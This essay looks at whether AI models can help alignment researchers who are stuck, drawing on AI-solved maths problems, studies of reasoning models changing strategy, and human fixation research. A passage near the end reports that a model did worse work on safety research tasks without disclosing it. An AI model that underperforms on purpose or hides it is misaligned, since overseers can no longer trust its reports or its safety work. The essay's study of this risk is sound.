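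Demski now uses logical induction to study trust. His plan, described in MATS's *Abram Demski*, is to represent human progress in science and philosophy with one logical inductor and progress in AI with another, and to study when the first should trust the second. He has put this ahead of perfecting decision theory because he wants to model something a little closer to what happens at leading AI companies. *what comes with cheap math* describes the same aim, and the hope that such models will show when AI that improves itself is likely to go well or badly. According to *understanding trust project update*, a project on trust took on four trainees in spring 2025, two of whom became co-authors of a paper.

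None of this is yet a method for making an actual AI safer. A theorem about when one logical inductor should trust another would apply to a real system only if that system reasoned enough like a logical inductor, and researchers disagree about whether language models do. Critics of agent foundations complain more broadly that, after many years, the field still hasn't connected its idealised reasoners to the AI systems that companies build.

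## Can AI models help when researchers are stuck?

By December 2026, AI models had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, including one from 1859. Whether researchers stuck on a conceptual alignment problem can expect similar help depends on how the models solved these problems, because combining known methods is a different task from coming up with a new concept.

### Where the solutions came from

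In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. His best arrangement was a square grid. A point in the middle of a large grid has only four others at a distance of 1, but 16 at a distance of √65, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². Shrinking the grid until √65 becomes the unit gives about four times as many pairs, and using some larger numbers in place of 65 gives even more. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better than a grid, and specifically that the number of pairs cannot keep growing as fast as n to any fixed power above 1, such as n^1.01.

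OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had refuted the conjecture. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified proof in which the power exceeds 1 by about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Any fixed excess above 1, however small, is enough to refute the conjecture.

The proof starts from Erdős's grid. Mathematicians can treat its points as numbers in a simple number system, and then try a more complicated system. The natural approach is to choose one system and use more and more of its prime numbers. Will Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote the *Remarks*, points out that every system then gives about the same result as the grid, so nothing suggests that the choice of system matters. The model instead kept the primes fixed and used an infinite series of increasingly complicated systems. Number theorists had already shown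 that suitable series exist. The solution extends a known construction with tools from a distant field and needed no new theory.

People had missed the counterexample for several reasons. Most believed Erdős, so they tried to prove the conjecture. Tim Gowers had thought about the problem a little, but it never occurred to him to try to disprove it. Jacob Tsimerman did look for a counterexample and even thought of using ever more complicated systems. He made no progress, and such attempts take a lot of time and often fail. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that a group with the right expertise could have found a counterexample in about the time spent studying the model's. But nobody had a reason to bring such a group together.

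According to Arul Shankar, most of the model's written reasoning, by contrast, was an attempt to build a counterexample, and it ran quickly through ideas from many areas of mathematics before settling on one. One passage resembles re-encoding. The complexity of the number systems would normally be a nuisance, but the model wrote that it might be "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples".

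Gowers suggests a rough way to measure how hard a solution is to find. Imagine the shortest list of hints that would let an expert reconstruct the proof. If the list contains k bits of information and the reconstruction takes time t, then

difficulty = 2^k + t

because someone without the hints could try all 2^k possible lists. There are about a thousand lists of 10 bits and about a trillion of 40 bits. Surprising hints should count for more. "Look for a counterexample" might seem to be worth one bit, since the alternative is to look for a proof. But if experts give a counterexample only a 5% chance, its surprisal is about 4.3 bits.

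Gowers guessed that the hints for this solution would be fairly short. Larry Guth and Nets Katz's earlier proof of a related conjecture would have needed many more hints, because several of its ideas had no obvious connection with the problem. Gowers thought AI might have an advantage mainly on problems that need only fairly short hints, but he also bet that it would soon solve problems that nobody could dismiss as easier than expected.

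Harder results followed in October, when OpenAI announced 377 of them, including a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. This is a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which states that certain zeros of a function connected with the prime numbers all lie on one line. The weaker form only rules out zeros in a strip at the edge of the region where they could lie. Mathematicians had expected a proof to require new concepts, but Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that it relied on hidden connections between old ones. Alexander Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł had built some of its tools for a different problem, and Georgia Tech's *Dunn’s Research Contributes to OpenAI’s Proof of the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Dunn did not expect to see them used this way. People in the fortress experiments mostly failed at the same step of noticing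 that something they already knew was relevant.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis he had developed with the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, according to *The Waring-Goldbach problem in short intervals under the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge had pointed Claude towards a combination of two quite different ideas, one of which was new. It is hard to say how much of the rest is new, because hardly anybody can follow it yet.

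The search for elliptic curves of high rank offers a contrast. These curves are equations of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, and a curve's rank is the number of independent families of solutions in fractions it has. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that AI-assisted searches through roughly 10 billion billion curves raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32 between August and November 2026. All the new curves came from a technique Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit. Blair Butler, who helped find one of the record curves, thinks that answering this would take a new idea, and his collaborator Lewis Combes sees no hint that any person or computer has one.

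These cases are also a selection of successes. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that one of Google DeepMind's agents solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, or about 2.5%, for a few hundred dollars per problem. A low success rate matters little when attempts are cheap and failures are easy to recognise. This also applies to ideas within a single project. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes an earlier attempt on the Riemann hypothesis, in August, in which Claude generated more than 600 initial ideas and coordinated about 60 copies of itself or other agents. The attempt raised the share of zeros known to lie on the critical line from about 42% to more than 66%, though it did not prove the hypothesis.

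### Do models change their approach when they are stuck?

Noticing that an idea has failed and rethinking the problem is a different task from generating 600 ideas. Models that write out their reasoning before answering sometimes write "wait" and change course, which some researchers have called an Aha moment. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026) tested whether these changes of course help. They trained small Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models to solve problems and tested them repeatedly during training. They then used GPT-4o to look for changes of strategy in more than a million written attempts.

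By their definition, a model has an Aha moment on a problem at a given stage of training if it meets three conditions:

- At every earlier stage, it mostly failed on the problem.
- At those stages, it rarely changed strategy partway through an attempt.
- It now succeeds more often in attempts with a change of strategy than in its attempts overall.

Here, the change has to come with better results, unlike the human Aha experience, a feeling that can accompany a wrong answer.

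Changes of strategy occurred in about 6% of attempts, and Aha moments were rarer still. The smallest model, which d'Aliberti and Ribeiro studied most closely, worked on maths problems, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding cars out of the way:

| Task | Attempts with a change of strategy | Right, with a change | Right, without one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crossword clues | 1.2% | 20% | 10% |
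| Maths problems | 2.6% | 14% | 33% |
| Rush Hour | 14.3% | Almost none | Almost none |

Over all three tasks, the model was right in 2.6% of attempts with a change and 16.4% of those without, but this comparison exaggerates the harm because more than four-fifths of the changes occurred in Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved either way. The maths results are better evidence. After allowing for differences between problems, attempts with a change were still about eight percentage points less likely to be right. But the changes may not have caused the failures, since a model is presumably more likely to change course when an attempt is already going badly.

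Cryptic crossword clues are the task most like an insight problem, because their obvious reading misleads. Changing strategy on these clues was associated with better results, but after adjusting for clue difficulty, the difference could have been due to chance.

Telling the model to reconsider worked better than waiting for it to do so on its own. When d'Aliberti and Ribeiro asked for a second attempt with an instruction to think again, accuracy in maths rose from 32% to 41%. The second attempt corrected 50,574 wrong answers and made 23,500 right ones wrong. Some of this gain may come from having a second try. On the crossword clues, accuracy hardly changed.

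These models were far weaker than the ones that solved open problems in 2026. *AhaPro* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on 400 rebus puzzles, which hide a word or phrase in a picture. The best model solved 57% and the worst 14%. Guo and colleagues went through the models' written reasoning step by step, recording each candidate answer, the clues behind it and any conflict between the two.

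All 11 models were more accurate in their final answers than in their first ones, so rethinking helped somewhat. But the models also dropped between 8% and 60% of the better interpretations they found, depending on the model. In attempts where a model wrote that its answer conflicted with a clue, it then failed to revise effectively between 33% and 67% of the time.

Guo and colleagues then removed the earlier reasoning after a conflict appeared. The models became less likely to keep the wrong answer, but only slightly more likely to find the right one. Similarly, people who draw outside the square in the nine-dot puzzle can still fail to solve it. When the models explored several lines of reasoning separately, they sometimes produced the right answer but failed to choose it. Written reasoning may leave out part of what determines a model's answer, so these results don't prove how the models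 work inside. They do suggest that someone using an AI on a stuck problem should sometimes start a new conversation instead of adding to a long one.

### Do AI suggestions free people from fixation?

An AI could help a researcher rethink a problem even if it is bad at rethinking its own attempts. Experiments with people have had mixed results. In a 2024 study by Samangi Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues, 60 people sketched design ideas after seeing an example. Those who used an AI image generator stayed closer to the example than those who worked without help, and their ideas were fewer, less varied and less original.

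In an experiment also published in 2024, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser had 293 people write very short stories, some with story ideas from GPT-4. Raters judged stories about 8% more novel when the writer could ask for up to five of these ideas, but the stories also resembled one another more. A similar effect could harm alignment research. If many researchers ask the same model the same question, they may all adopt its way of describing the problem, along with any mistakes in it.

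Evidence from expert Go players is more encouraging. In 2023, Minkyu Shin and colleagues published an analysis of 5.8 million moves made by professionals between 1950 and 2021. After AI programs had beaten the best players, professionals made better decisions and more often played moves that nobody had played before. Other changes in the game may have contributed, but the programs seem to have freed players from some traditional ideas. However, Go players can use a program to check how a strange move affects their chances of winning, and they find out within hours who won, while alignment theorists have no comparable feedback.

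Ru (2026), in *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition*, offers a possible, purely theoretical explanation for the mixed results. When an AI restates a vague problem, it may spell out relations that the person had not noticed. It may also replace the vague version with a clearer but narrower one, so the person stops considering half-formed clues. This narrowing is especially risky for conceptual problems, because the missing concept may belong in the vague part. Researchers can reduce the risk by writing down their own description of the problem before asking an AI for one.

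### From mathematics to alignment

The strongest reason to use AI on a stuck alignment problem is that it can search for analogies across far more fields than one person knows. In the quasi-Riemann proof, a model made a useful connection that surprised even someone who had built the tools. AI also reduces the time needed to explore a new approach, which in Aenugu's terms lowers the cost of switching. Researchers may let a model spend an afternoon on an unpromising idea that they would never spend three months on themselves.

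In mathematics, though, somebody had usually stated the problem before an AI model worked on it. Thomas Bloom, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote about the unit distance result, had collected Erdős's problems on a website and worked out the most sensible version of each when Erdős had been unclear. Google DeepMind's agent worked only on problems that people had already written in formal logic. Much of the difficulty of a conceptual alignment problem is in stating it precisely.

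Logical induction illustrates the difference. In Gowers's terms, Garrabrant's idea about gamblers was a short hint. A model from 2026 could probably have found the proof from it, and might even have suggested the hint. But the hint was useful only because Garrabrant had already spent years arriving at his two goals. He could not have used a proof checker to confirm that they were the right ones.

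The lack of a quick test also makes an AI's suggestions slow to judge. Suppose a model produced a persuasive argument for each of 353 alignment proposals and nine were right, the same proportion as with the Erdős problems. A researcher who needed two days to find the flaw in each of the others would spend 688 days on them, or about three working years. Wood warns that it will often be easier for AI to convince people it has a proof than to produce a correct one, and she thinks even mathematicians are not ready for this. Alignment theorists are in a worse position because most of their arguments are not proofs.

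A computer can check a proof that nobody understands. The organisations behind Lean confirmed an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day, but Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that mathematicians are still struggling to understand it. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should give people insight and that this one does not. Their definition is disputable because mathematicians can rely on a theorem without understanding why it is true. In alignment, however, developers also have to decide whether the theorem's assumptions hold for the AI they are building. They can do this without following every step of the proof, but they need to understand the concepts in the theorem's statement.

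The unit distance proof was more useful in this respect. Its simplified version is only a few pages long, and four mathematicians, including Bloom, later used related techniques to disprove a version of another conjecture. A short, readable argument would probably help alignment theorists more than a long one they have to take on trust.

Researchers also need to know whether the model has really tried. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research tasks without saying so. People can measure such a shortfall when a task has a known answer. But nobody knows how good the ideas for a stuck problem ought to be, so researchers may take a model's poor ideas as evidence that the problem is hard.

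How a person describes a problem can also affect how well a model does on it. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, two amateurs who used GPT-5.2 on Erdős problems, found that it made little progress if they told it nobody knew the answer. They did better when they made the problem seem easier than it was. This is their experience rather than an experiment, and newer models may behave differently. Still, a researcher who gets nothing useful from one model should describe the problem differently and try a model from another company before drawing conclusions about the problem.

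These difficulties matter less when the AI's job is to find flaws. The unit distance result was a counterexample to something nearly all experts believed, and the model found it partly by pursuing an unpopular possibility. In the Alignment Research Center's exchanges between a proposer and a breaker, an AI could play the breaker and search for situations in which a proposed training method would fail. A researcher can then examine each situation without having to trust the AI. If the AI finds none, the researcher has learned much less.
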